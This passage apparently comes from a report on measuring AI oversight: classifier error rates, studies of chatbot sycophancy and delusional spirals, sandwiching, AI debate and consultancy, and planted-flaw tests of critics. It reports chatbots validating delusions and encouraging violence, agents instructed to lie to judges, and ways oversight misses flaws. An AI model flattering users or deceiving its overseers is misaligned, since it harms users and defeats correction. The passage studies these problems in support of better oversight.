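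Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on several scales, each with the levels none, mild, moderate and severe. It rated the potential for reality distortion as severe in 0.076% of all conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development.

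The researchers also looked for signs that the potential distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual "action distortion" in 0.018%. Some users had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and then told Claude "it wasn't me". The researchers think both rates are probably lower bounds, because people who later regret something may never return to the chat to say so.

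To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A one-level error can still affect the results, because the study often reports moderate and severe cases together, and confusing mild with moderate changes that count. The researchers deliberately included many conversations that looked severe, so these percentages do not measure how often Opus wrongly flags ordinary ones. They also checked the screening step on 5,000 other conversations, where it discarded about 12% of those in which Opus found moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This check compares one model with another, so it cannot reveal cases that both missed.

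A study of single conversations also cannot follow anyone over time. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the long chat histories of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. They used Gemini 3 Flash to check 391,562 messages for 28 features. It found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages and delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

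Moore and colleagues compared Gemini's coding with their own on 560 messages. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.566. The researchers agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.613 on a related measure. This suggests that Gemini was almost as consistent with them as they were with one another, but kappa does not determine Gemini's false positive or false negative rate. If 10% of messages have some feature, a coder with 60% sensitivity and 96% specificity would have a kappa of about 0.57, and so would one with 90% sensitivity and 89% specificity. The first would flag about 10% of messages and the second about 19%.

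The 19 histories show in detail how chatbots behaved in some terrible cases, and journalists had confirmed the real-life events in some of them. But the researchers selected users who reported harm and showed signs of delusion. Without similar histories from people who were not harmed, nobody can tell whether sycophancy was more common in the harmful cases.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) has the same limitation. It examined 185 survey reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots, including 11 that mentioned suicidal thoughts and four that mentioned a death by suicide. In 59 reports (32%), the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The true share may be higher, since respondents may not have mentioned everything the chatbot did, and some were describing someone else's experience.

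### Correcting for an imperfect classifier

An AI system that searches conversations for harm is an overseer with its own error rates, and the correction for imperfect judges applies to it:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

When harm is rare, the answer depends heavily on specificity. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 0.80:

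| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.1% |
| 0.97 | 2.6% |
| 0.96 | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.95, the classifier would flag 5% of conversations even if all were harmless. Any lower specificity would make the estimate negative, which would mean that the assumed error rates do not fit these conversations. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 0.97, lowering sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 raises the estimate only from 2.6% to 3.5%.

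An evaluator has to measure both error rates on conversations that people have labelled, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives how much uncertainty this adds. If the classifier has processed a very large number of conversations, the variance of the estimate is roughly

[(1 − b)² · c(1 − c)/m₀ + b² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²,

where b is the true rate, s the sensitivity, c the specificity, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful conversations. With 500 harmless and 100 harmful ones, the 95% confidence interval around the 2.6% runs from about 0.7% to 4.5%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the first term, so labelling more harmful conversations would barely help. Narrowing the interval to half a point either side would take about 10,000 labelled harmless ones alongside the same 100 harmful ones. The paper recommends starting with a small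 pilot sample, then using its results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

Very low rates are even harder to estimate. *Who's in Charge?* argues that its classifiers for actual disempowerment probably raise few false alarms, since otherwise they would have flagged many more conversations. This is true, but even a false-alarm rate of 0.048% would account for every detection of actual reality distortion. The true rate of actual reality distortion is probably above zero, because the researchers had found a few convincing examples in conversations that users had submitted as feedback. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 12,500 labelled harmless conversations without a single false alarm to show that false alarms made up less than half of the detections.

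Having people read a random sample of the roughly 720 flagged conversations would take far less work. If 150 out of 200 were genuine, about three-quarters of the flags would be right. This would not reveal cases the classifier missed. Privacy was the obstacle in Anthropic's study, where software processed the 1.5 million conversations without people reading them. Moore and colleagues could read their participants' messages because the participants or their families had shared them.

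Error rates can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that disempowerment potential became more common. The researchers offer several possible explanations, including changes in who gives feedback. A change in the classifier's accuracy could also produce the increase. If the true rate stayed at 2.6% but a newer model's style reduced the classifier's specificity from 0.97 to 0.95, the flagged rate would rise from 5% to about 7%.

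Such differences between models do occur. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports that an AI judge of biology answers had a sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. The paper also tests PPI++, which held up better in simulations with poor judges. In this method, people label a random sample of the conversations, and the evaluator uses the classifier to adjust for any chance difference between the sample and the full set. Suppose people find harm in 3.0% of 1,000 conversations, and the classifier flags 5.5% of that sample but 5.0% of all conversations. The sample probably contains slightly too much harm, so the method lowers the estimate by a fraction of the half-point difference. With a fraction of 0.4, which is about right for this classifier, the estimate is 3.0% − 0.4 × 0.5% = 2.8%. A less accurate classifier gets a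 smaller fraction, so the estimate stays closer to the rate people found.

### Users' approval and later judgement

Users' answers about whether a conversation did them good depend on what they know at the time. *Who's in Charge?* found above-average approval for potentially disempowering conversations, including those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs and still held them. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their own values, probably because the classifier often identified these cases by expressions of regret, which came from users who had already noticed a problem.

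Developers often train chatbots with preference models, which predict which responses people will like. The researchers tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. Users appeared to like disempowering conversations, but choosing the responses that the preference model scored highest neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers by much.

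Asking people to rate an AI conversation again later can capture outcomes they hadn't seen at first. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated 71 of their AI conversations immediately and again at a follow-up. Their trust in the AI tended to fall, and this was the only statistically significant change among the qualities they rated (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence from so few people. Their reasons are more informative, because some changed their ratings after running the AI's code or trying its ideas.

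People cannot revise their opinion in this way if they never see the consequences. *Tailored to you* (2026) asked participants in a study of personalised chatbots whether they regretted sharing information or making certain decisions. Those with personalised chatbots did not report significantly more regret than the others, although the results do not rule out a small increase. Participants in every group also rated their chatbot as more competent over time, so a developer without a control group might have attributed the improvement to personalisation.

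Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared users' opinions with an independent measure. Agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, without consulting them during the negotiations. In two of the market's four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

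The employees did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. An overseer who relied on the fairness ratings would have concluded that the two agents served people equally well.

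The repeated runs also came close to showing how one person would have fared with a different agent. One employee's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. The comparison is imperfect because other people's agents also changed between runs. Anthropic could restart the market with the same instructions and belongings because the employees did not take part in the negotiations. The bank could not do this with the finance agent, because a client who sees its trades every week would react to them, and the bank could not undo those reactions.

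## Evidence from questions whose answers only experts know

In Project Deal, the evaluators could compare people's opinions with the prices their agents had obtained. Medical and legal questions often have no such record, but a specialist may know the answer. An evaluator can hide the specialist's answer, ask a non-specialist to oversee an AI system's work on the question, and then compare the non-specialist's verdict with the hidden answer.

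### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed this kind of test in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the AI system's ability lies between that of two groups of people. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses questions that experts can answer reliably and novices cannot. The AI system should know much of what is needed but still make mistakes.
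2. The experts, their answers and anything they have written stay away from the novices.
3. The novices use the AI system with some oversight method, such as cross-examining it or hearing two copies of it debate, until they are satisfied with their answers.
4. The evaluator scores those answers against the experts'.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people with no medical training who want reliable advice from a language model. The model was trained on a lot of medical research and also a lot of nonsense. The novices might accept only advice that the model gives consistently, and clinicians would then check whether this worked. If it didn't, the researchers would change the method and try again. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to check the result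 on questions that no expert can answer.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version, in which participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and used existing answer keys instead of live experts. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which contains exam questions from school to professional level, and QuALITY, which contains questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. The QuALITY participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, while the model had the full text. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and 100 without it.

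| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined answer of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The model dates from 2022 and was far weaker than current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. They showed that the design could work, because people with the model did better than either people or the model alone and still had room to improve before matching the experts.

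The table leaves out one participant from each task because these two scored 84% and 89% without help. Excluding them is defensible, since someone who beats the model is not a novice, but it also removes people whom the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which overseers of real work would not. The participants probably learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points on average between the first and second halves.

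The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, their combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. An overseer without an answer key would have acted on all 84 without being able to detect the overconfidence.

### When overseers trust the system

Bowman's participants said they asked the model for individual facts before asking for an answer, tested each option separately, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. These skills would be useful to an overseer, but they may not explain the scores. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people who had more than one exchange with the model about an MMLU question were significantly less likely to get it right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations,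 but Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 57%, as the participants did alone. The model also scored 57% when asked directly, without elaborate prompting. If the person copies the model instead of guessing, the expected score is

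0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

which is what participants achieved with the model's help. This assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model is equally accurate on the others. Copying requires no ability to notice the model's mistakes, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. It is a less convincing explanation for QuALITY, where participants could search the story for passages the model had quoted.

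Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that novices would know little about. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI system's initial answer was right three times out of four.

In one experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to the system. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the system's initial answers. Half of them also read arguments the system had written for both sides. Reading these made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but improved their accuracy on the questions the system had got wrong.

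In the other study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that its answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without suggestions. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to be useful, which may be why the suggestions did not help.

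The online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong, including a group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A participant who expects GPT-4 to be right and finds that one of its supporting claims is true may become more confident in its conclusion, even though the mistake is elsewhere.

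Another possible explanation is that the websites that misled participants contained the same errors or ambiguities that had misled GPT-4. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to research the questions with or without seeing the system's answer. The study included ten people who worked without AI, but they were not part of the randomised comparison. They averaged 73%, and the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers.

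The averages are almost the same, but the overseers behind them could differ greatly in how many mistakes they catch. If a system is right 75% of the time, an overseer who accepts all its answers is also right 75% of the time but catches none of its mistakes, which is a sensitivity of zero. An overseer who ignores the system and picks the right one of two answers 73% of the time, whether or not the system is right, disagrees with 73% of the system's wrong answers and agrees with 73% of its right ones.

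### Debates about a hidden text

An overseer who hears only one side may not know what to doubt. In a debate, two AI systems or people argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If this holds, a system trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories from QuALITY. Both debaters had read the story, and one defended the correct answer while the other defended a wrong one. The judge never saw the story. In 91% of debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they had almost no information about which was correct apart from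 the debate itself.

In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software had verified. The judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. A judge who gave the correct answer a final probability p after continuing the debate t times received a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

For example, a judge who continued for two more rounds and ended 90% confident in the correct answer scored about −0.25, while one who stopped immediately at 50% scored −1. Judges therefore had a reason to report their real beliefs and to stop when they were unlikely to learn much from another round.

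Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the correct answer only half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy several months after they began collecting debates.

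Michael and colleagues also examined why judges made mistakes. In 46% of mistaken debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate before the debaters could answer the judge's final reasoning. In consultancies, 52% of mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the evidence. They expect debate's advantage to grow as the experts improve, because better debaters should miss fewer arguments and better consultants should mislead judges more effectively. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference.

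*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) repeated the comparison using language models that had information the judges lacked. This time debate also did better than consultancy when the experts were AIs, and human judges' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Recchia and colleagues note that in these experiments judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

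Both studies made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, but a real system would normally defend the answer it considers right. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) let the consultant choose its side and used weaker language models as judges. According to Recchia and colleagues, debate had no consistent overall advantage over this consultant. Debate made judges more accurate when the stronger model was wrong (higher sensitivity) and less accurate when the model was right (lower specificity).

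*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which judges already had opinions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Among judges with mainstream prior beliefs, consultancy reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Debate can therefore also help people who already have opinions on a subject, though the gain was much smaller than with the hidden stories.

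Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than hearing a modern frontier model argue for its preferred answer. That is a demanding comparison, because if a system is right 90% of the time, a judge who always accepts its answers will be right more often than the judges in Michael's debates were.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

High accuracy is weak evidence for an oversight method if the judge simply trusts the system. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a method in which the system picks an answer and the judge always accepts it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who always trusted it would therefore be very accurate, but training the system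 on that judge's verdicts would reward lies as much as the truth.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure that reward directly. The evaluator has an AI agent argue for the correct answer and records the probability that the judge then gives to it, p₁. The evaluator also has an agent argue for a wrong answer and records the probability that the judge gives to that one, p₀. The agent score difference is

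log p₁ − log p₀.

It is positive if telling the truth earns the agent a better score than lying, and negative if lying earns more. For example, if the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. Here is how that compares with some other judges:

| | p₁ (truthful agent) | p₀ (lying agent) | Agent score difference |
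|---|---|---|---|
| Judge believes everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge listens to one expert | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Judge ignores the agent | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| Judge hears a debate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |

The judge who ignores the agent gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, whatever the agent argues. Listening to one expert makes truthful agents and liars each 0.2 more believable, which is a proportionally larger gain for the liars. When two equally able debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same arguments whichever debater the evaluator is scoring. The probabilities the judge gives the two debaters' answers then add up to 1, so the measure contains the same information as the judge's own score.

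Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as agents, some of which had a calculator. These results use a variant based on Brier scores, in which 0 means that honesty brings no advantage and 2 is the maximum. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format. The judge alone scored 1.24, and a judge that read a single argument scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could question a single agent, scored 0.28 to 0.37, far below the judge alone.

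The experiment was small and used only one judge model. Debate's advantage over no help was modest and might differ on problems that the judge could not solve. The agents lied because the researchers told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive might lie better.

An average can also hide the worst cases. Suppose the difference is 0.5 on nine kinds of question and −2 on the tenth. The average is 0.25, so honesty seems to be the better strategy, but a system trained on these verdicts could learn to lie about the tenth kind. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases for this reason. The measure also needs an answer key, because the evaluator has to know which agent was telling the truth.

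### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can reject a wrong answer without having found what is wrong with it. Suppose a reviewer of medical advice distrusts any answer that mentions an unfamiliar drug. If the wrong answers in the test happen to be the ones that mention such drugs, the reviewer will get a perfect score. But the reviewer would miss a fatal dose of a familiar drug, and a system trained on the reviewer's verdicts would learn to avoid unfamiliar drugs instead of bad advice.

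To detect this, an evaluator needs to know which answers are wrong and where the mistakes are. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled *FindTheFlaws*, five sets of worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors in most of the flawed solutions. They asked several AI models whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. A Claude model then compared each explanation with the expert's.

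On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse than both at identifying what the flaw was. An evaluator who recorded only whether each model judged a solution sound or flawed would have missed this difference.

In the hardest test, arguments about computer programs reached the right conclusion for a bad reason. For example, an argument might correctly state that a program fails but blame the wrong line. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these arguments, and human experts did so in 26%. This suggests that judges pay less attention to the reasoning when they agree with the conclusion. But experts may have described the same flaw differently from the reference note, or found a real flaw that the note did not mention, so some of these "failures" may be disagreements.

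These results are for AI judges, so they do not show how often people in debate or sandwiching experiments are right for the wrong reasons. Evaluators could measure this by asking judges to name the decisive flaw before they see the answer. Michael and colleagues' analysis of mistakes covered only the debates that judges got wrong, so it could not show how many of the other 84% they got right by luck.

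### When the experts are wrong

All these tests treat the experts' answers as correct, but in *TheoPhysEval* several answers first marked wrong exposed errors in the specialists' own solutions. Chandra and colleagues also report that some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems. An expert who relied on AI may share its mistakes, and a novice who accepts such a mistake in an oversight test would then get credit for it.

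The question can also be flawed. In an example from Ansari and colleagues, solvers must find the energy of a magnetic system without being told which of two common conventions to use. The two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. An overseer would be right to accept either answer, but the answer key includes only one.

Errors in the expert answers become more damaging as AI systems improve. Suppose 5% of the expert answers are wrong, and a system answers 1,000 questions without any of its mistakes matching the faulty answers. If the system is right 60% of the time, 430 of its answers would be marked wrong, including 400 real mistakes and 30 correct answers. A perfect overseer would flag only the 400 real mistakes, so it would appear to have a sensitivity of 93%.

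If the system is right 98% of the time, there are 20 real mistakes, but the key also marks 49 correct answers wrong. The same perfect overseer now appears to have a sensitivity of 20/69, or 29%. An overseer who has learned the experts' errors would appear much more sensitive.

In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, 98 of the rejected questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions. The question or reference answer was defective in 86 of them, and the model was at fault in 8. Testing an overseer against the original marks on these questions would mostly have measured whether it repeated the benchmark's mistakes.

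Evaluators can reduce the problem by having several experts solve each question independently. It also helps to have the experts recheck cases where a capable system's answer differs from theirs, as it did in *TheoPhysEval*, but only while they can still recognise their own errors.

### Beyond the experts

Sandwiching requires someone who knows more than the AI system, and on some kinds of question no one does. With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval*. An evaluator could still use these problems to sandwich a weaker model, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27, or GLM 5.3, which solved 21, with physicists from neighbouring fields as the novices. But this would show how well the novices oversee a system that makes many mistakes, some of which Chandra and colleagues think an expert would find obvious. A stronger system's mistakes may be rarer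 and harder to notice.

There is a reasonable case for extrapolating. An evaluator could test the same method with school pupils overseeing work that undergraduates can check, then with undergraduates overseeing work that doctors can check, and then with doctors overseeing work that leading specialists can check. If the method worked at every level and in many subjects, it would be surprising if it failed as soon as the system became slightly better than the specialists.

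Expert-only questions are convincing evidence only if they get harder as the systems become more capable. Recchia and colleagues point to an experiment in which more capable AI judges did better at evaluating debates, but the difficulty of the questions stayed the same, so the better judges may have just known more of the answers. If a method starts to fail on questions slightly too hard for specialists, the failure will not show up in the scores, because nobody can produce the answer key. An expert who cannot answer a question may still be able to rule out some answers, but that gives only a partial label.

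Tests with a hidden text show how well a method conveys information the judge can use, which may be easier than making up for a lack of skill. Michael's judges had not read the story, but they could have understood it. With enough rounds, the debaters could have quoted all of it, and the judges would have known as much as the debaters. But an overseer who cannot follow an advanced piece of physics may not understand it even after reading every line.

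For the finance agent, a panel of accountants could provide hidden answers about whether the agent broke the client's instructions or paid an unnecessary tax. An evaluator could then test whether a layperson with an AI assistant reaches the same conclusions. The accountants' opinions on whether the agent harmed the client would be less useful as hidden answers, because a layperson who agreed with them might only be matching their guess.

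## Evidence from errors planted on purpose

When nobody can write the correct answer to a question, somebody may still be able to make an answer worse. An evaluator who deletes a safety check from a program knows about one error in it, even if no expert could find all the others. Leike explained in 2023 how to test an oversight method with such errors, using a design by William Saunders, then a colleague at OpenAI:

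1. The evaluator takes a real request and an AI system's real answer to it.
2. A person or another AI system puts a subtle flaw into a copy of the answer and records what it is.
3. The evaluator shows each judge either the original or the altered copy, chosen at random.
4. Some of the judges also get help from an AI, such as a written critique.
5. The evaluator compares how often judges with and without help find the flaw.

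No judge sees both versions, because comparing them would reveal the flaw. The task is real, the flaw can be hard to find, and the evaluator knows where it is, so the design nearly meets Leike's three requirements.

The share of planted flaws that judges find is their sensitivity to flaws of that kind. Specificity is harder to measure. The altered copy is worse than the original, but the original may have its own flaws, so a judge who criticises the original may be right.

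### Critiques of summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried an early version of this. They asked reviewers to list everything wrong with short summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries were written by a language model, some by people doing their best, and some by people who made them misleading on purpose and noted what was wrong with them. Half of the reviewers also saw up to eight critiques by the model.

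Reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them, a difference of 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 32). The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the reviewers' criticisms valid when reviewers had the critiques and 73% when they did not. But reviewers with the critiques made more criticisms, so they also made more mistaken ones, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23.

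Reviewers criticised 78% of the model's own summaries with help, up from 54% without it. The increase could mean that they noticed more real flaws or that they accepted more bad critiques. The result for the misleading summaries is easier to interpret because it measures whether reviewers found the intended flaw.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out mistakes in programs. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs subtle, McAleese and colleagues asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

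CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than other contractors did, although these contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. For programs with planted bugs, contractors preferred the AI's critiques to those by people more than 80% of the time. For ChatGPT's own bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone.

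The natural bugs were easier to find and less severe than the planted ones. But they all came from programs in which a person had already spotted a clear problem, so they may not resemble the bugs that people miss. To look for those, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where the critic claimed to find a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem made it substantially worse. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the critic had chosen which answers to question, but the critic did lead people to problems the first contractor had missed.

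The success with planted bugs did not carry over to natural mistakes in an experiment on harder programming problems. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a problem was correct, and knew the answer from running tests. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task, since they had sampled ChatGPT many times to find the solutions.

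All these models are now old, so the scores matter less than the differences between planted and natural errors. Because CriticGPT had learned mostly from planted bugs, it did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

### Flaws in research plans

Recent models can also miss planted flaws. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiments from well-regarded machine-learning papers and used language models to write two descriptions of each, one faithful to the paper and the other containing a methodological flaw, such as tuning one method more carefully than its rival. The descriptions were typically about 1,050 words long, and planting the flaw changed about 2% of the text.

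The researchers showed AI models both versions, in each order, and asked which experiment was sounder. Claude Opus 5 chose the original both times in 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, while random guessing would do so in 25%. Models often noticed the relevant issue but dismissed it as standard practice, or mistook a detailed description for a rigorous one.

An overseer of real research rarely has a sound version to compare against, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each description on its own from 0 to 100. Opus 5 was still the best model, scoring the original higher than the altered version in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On a comparable measure, every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it could see both versions.

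Some planted flaws are not real flaws. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review a sample of the pairs, and estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the planted flaws are valid. Among the reviewed pairs that three strong models had all got wrong, only 66% were valid. When reviewers did not accept a flaw, they mostly agreed that the edit had changed the experiment, but not that it had clearly made it worse. With code, the evaluator can run the program to see whether a planted bug breaks it, but the fuzzier the task, the harder it is to be sure that an alteration is a flaw.

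### Estimating how many errors remain

Evaluators can also use planted errors to estimate how many natural errors reviewers have missed. Suppose an evaluator plants 20 errors in a report. Reviewers, who don't know which errors are planted, find 15 of them (75%) and 30 natural errors. If they are equally good at finding natural errors, the report contained 30/0.75 = 40 natural errors and they missed 10.

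If natural errors are only half as easy to find, the reviewers found 37.5% of them. The report then contained 30/0.375 = 80, and they missed 50. In general, if reviewers find *p* of *P* planted errors and *n* natural ones, and a natural error is *r* times as likely to be found as a planted one, the estimated number of natural errors is

N = n / (r · p/P).

The results of the review are the same in every row of this table:

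| Ease of finding natural errors, relative to planted ones (*r*) | Share of natural errors found | Natural errors in total | Natural errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 90% | 33 | 3 |
| 1 | 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 80 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 400 | 370 |

The review itself cannot show which row is right. Chance adds uncertainty, because reviewers who find 15 of 20 planted errors could have a true success rate from about 51% to 91%. Even if *r* is 1, they could have missed between 3 and 29 natural errors. Planting more errors would narrow this range but would not help determine *r*.

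Someone also has to confirm that the 30 natural errors are real. If six are false alarms, the estimate falls from 40 to 32.

Errors that nobody notices are a worse problem. Suppose the report contains 40 natural errors that are as easy to find as the planted ones, and another 200 that the reviewers miss because they all share a mistaken assumption. The reviewers would still find about 15 planted errors and 30 natural ones, and the evaluator would conclude that they had missed 10 natural errors when they had missed 210. An evaluator who shares the assumption wouldn't think to plant errors of this kind.

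To estimate *r*, an evaluator needs natural errors that are known to exist. Errors that people have already caught, as in McAleese's study, are probably easier to find than the ones people missed, so an estimate based on them would be too high. Errors discovered in another way, such as when a program crashed months after its review, would give a better estimate.

### Planted errors that are too easy, or too obviously planted

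The main objection to all these tests is that planted errors may not resemble natural ones. They can differ in difficulty, for example, which depends partly on the evaluator's choices. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used language models to propose errors for a machine-learning paper that AI agents had written. It then removed duplicates and errors that reviewers would have almost no chance of finding in an hour, leaving 36. Removing the hardest errors is reasonable for comparing reviewers with and without an AI auditor, because everyone gets the same errors. But reviewers probably find a larger share of the 36 than they would of natural errors, since nobody removes the hardest natural errors.

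Evaluators can also make the errors too hard for unaided people. Leike suggested discarding planted flaws that people find, so that only subtle ones remain. This almost guarantees that unaided people will do badly, and the measured benefit of AI help applies only to flaws that people tend to miss.

Planting a flaw can also leave traces. A member of Leike's audience objected that the alteration might change the statistics of the text, so that a judge could detect the editing without recognising the flaw. Leike agreed that such clues could be difficult to remove. For example, if an evaluator adds a duplicate £400 payment to the finance agent's log but forgets to reduce the later balances, an overseer could flag the log because the sums don't add up, without noticing the duplicate payment. If one AI system plants the flaw and a similar one helps the judge, the helper may also recognise the kind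 of flaw that an AI introduces when asked to.

Evaluators have several ways to check whether planting an error left traces. McAleese and colleagues trained AI classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models did poorly, so the alterations probably left no obvious marks. Larger models did better, but they may have been recognising the bugs themselves. Ebadian and colleagues used AI checkers to reject pairs with unnatural prose or other clues to which version was altered.

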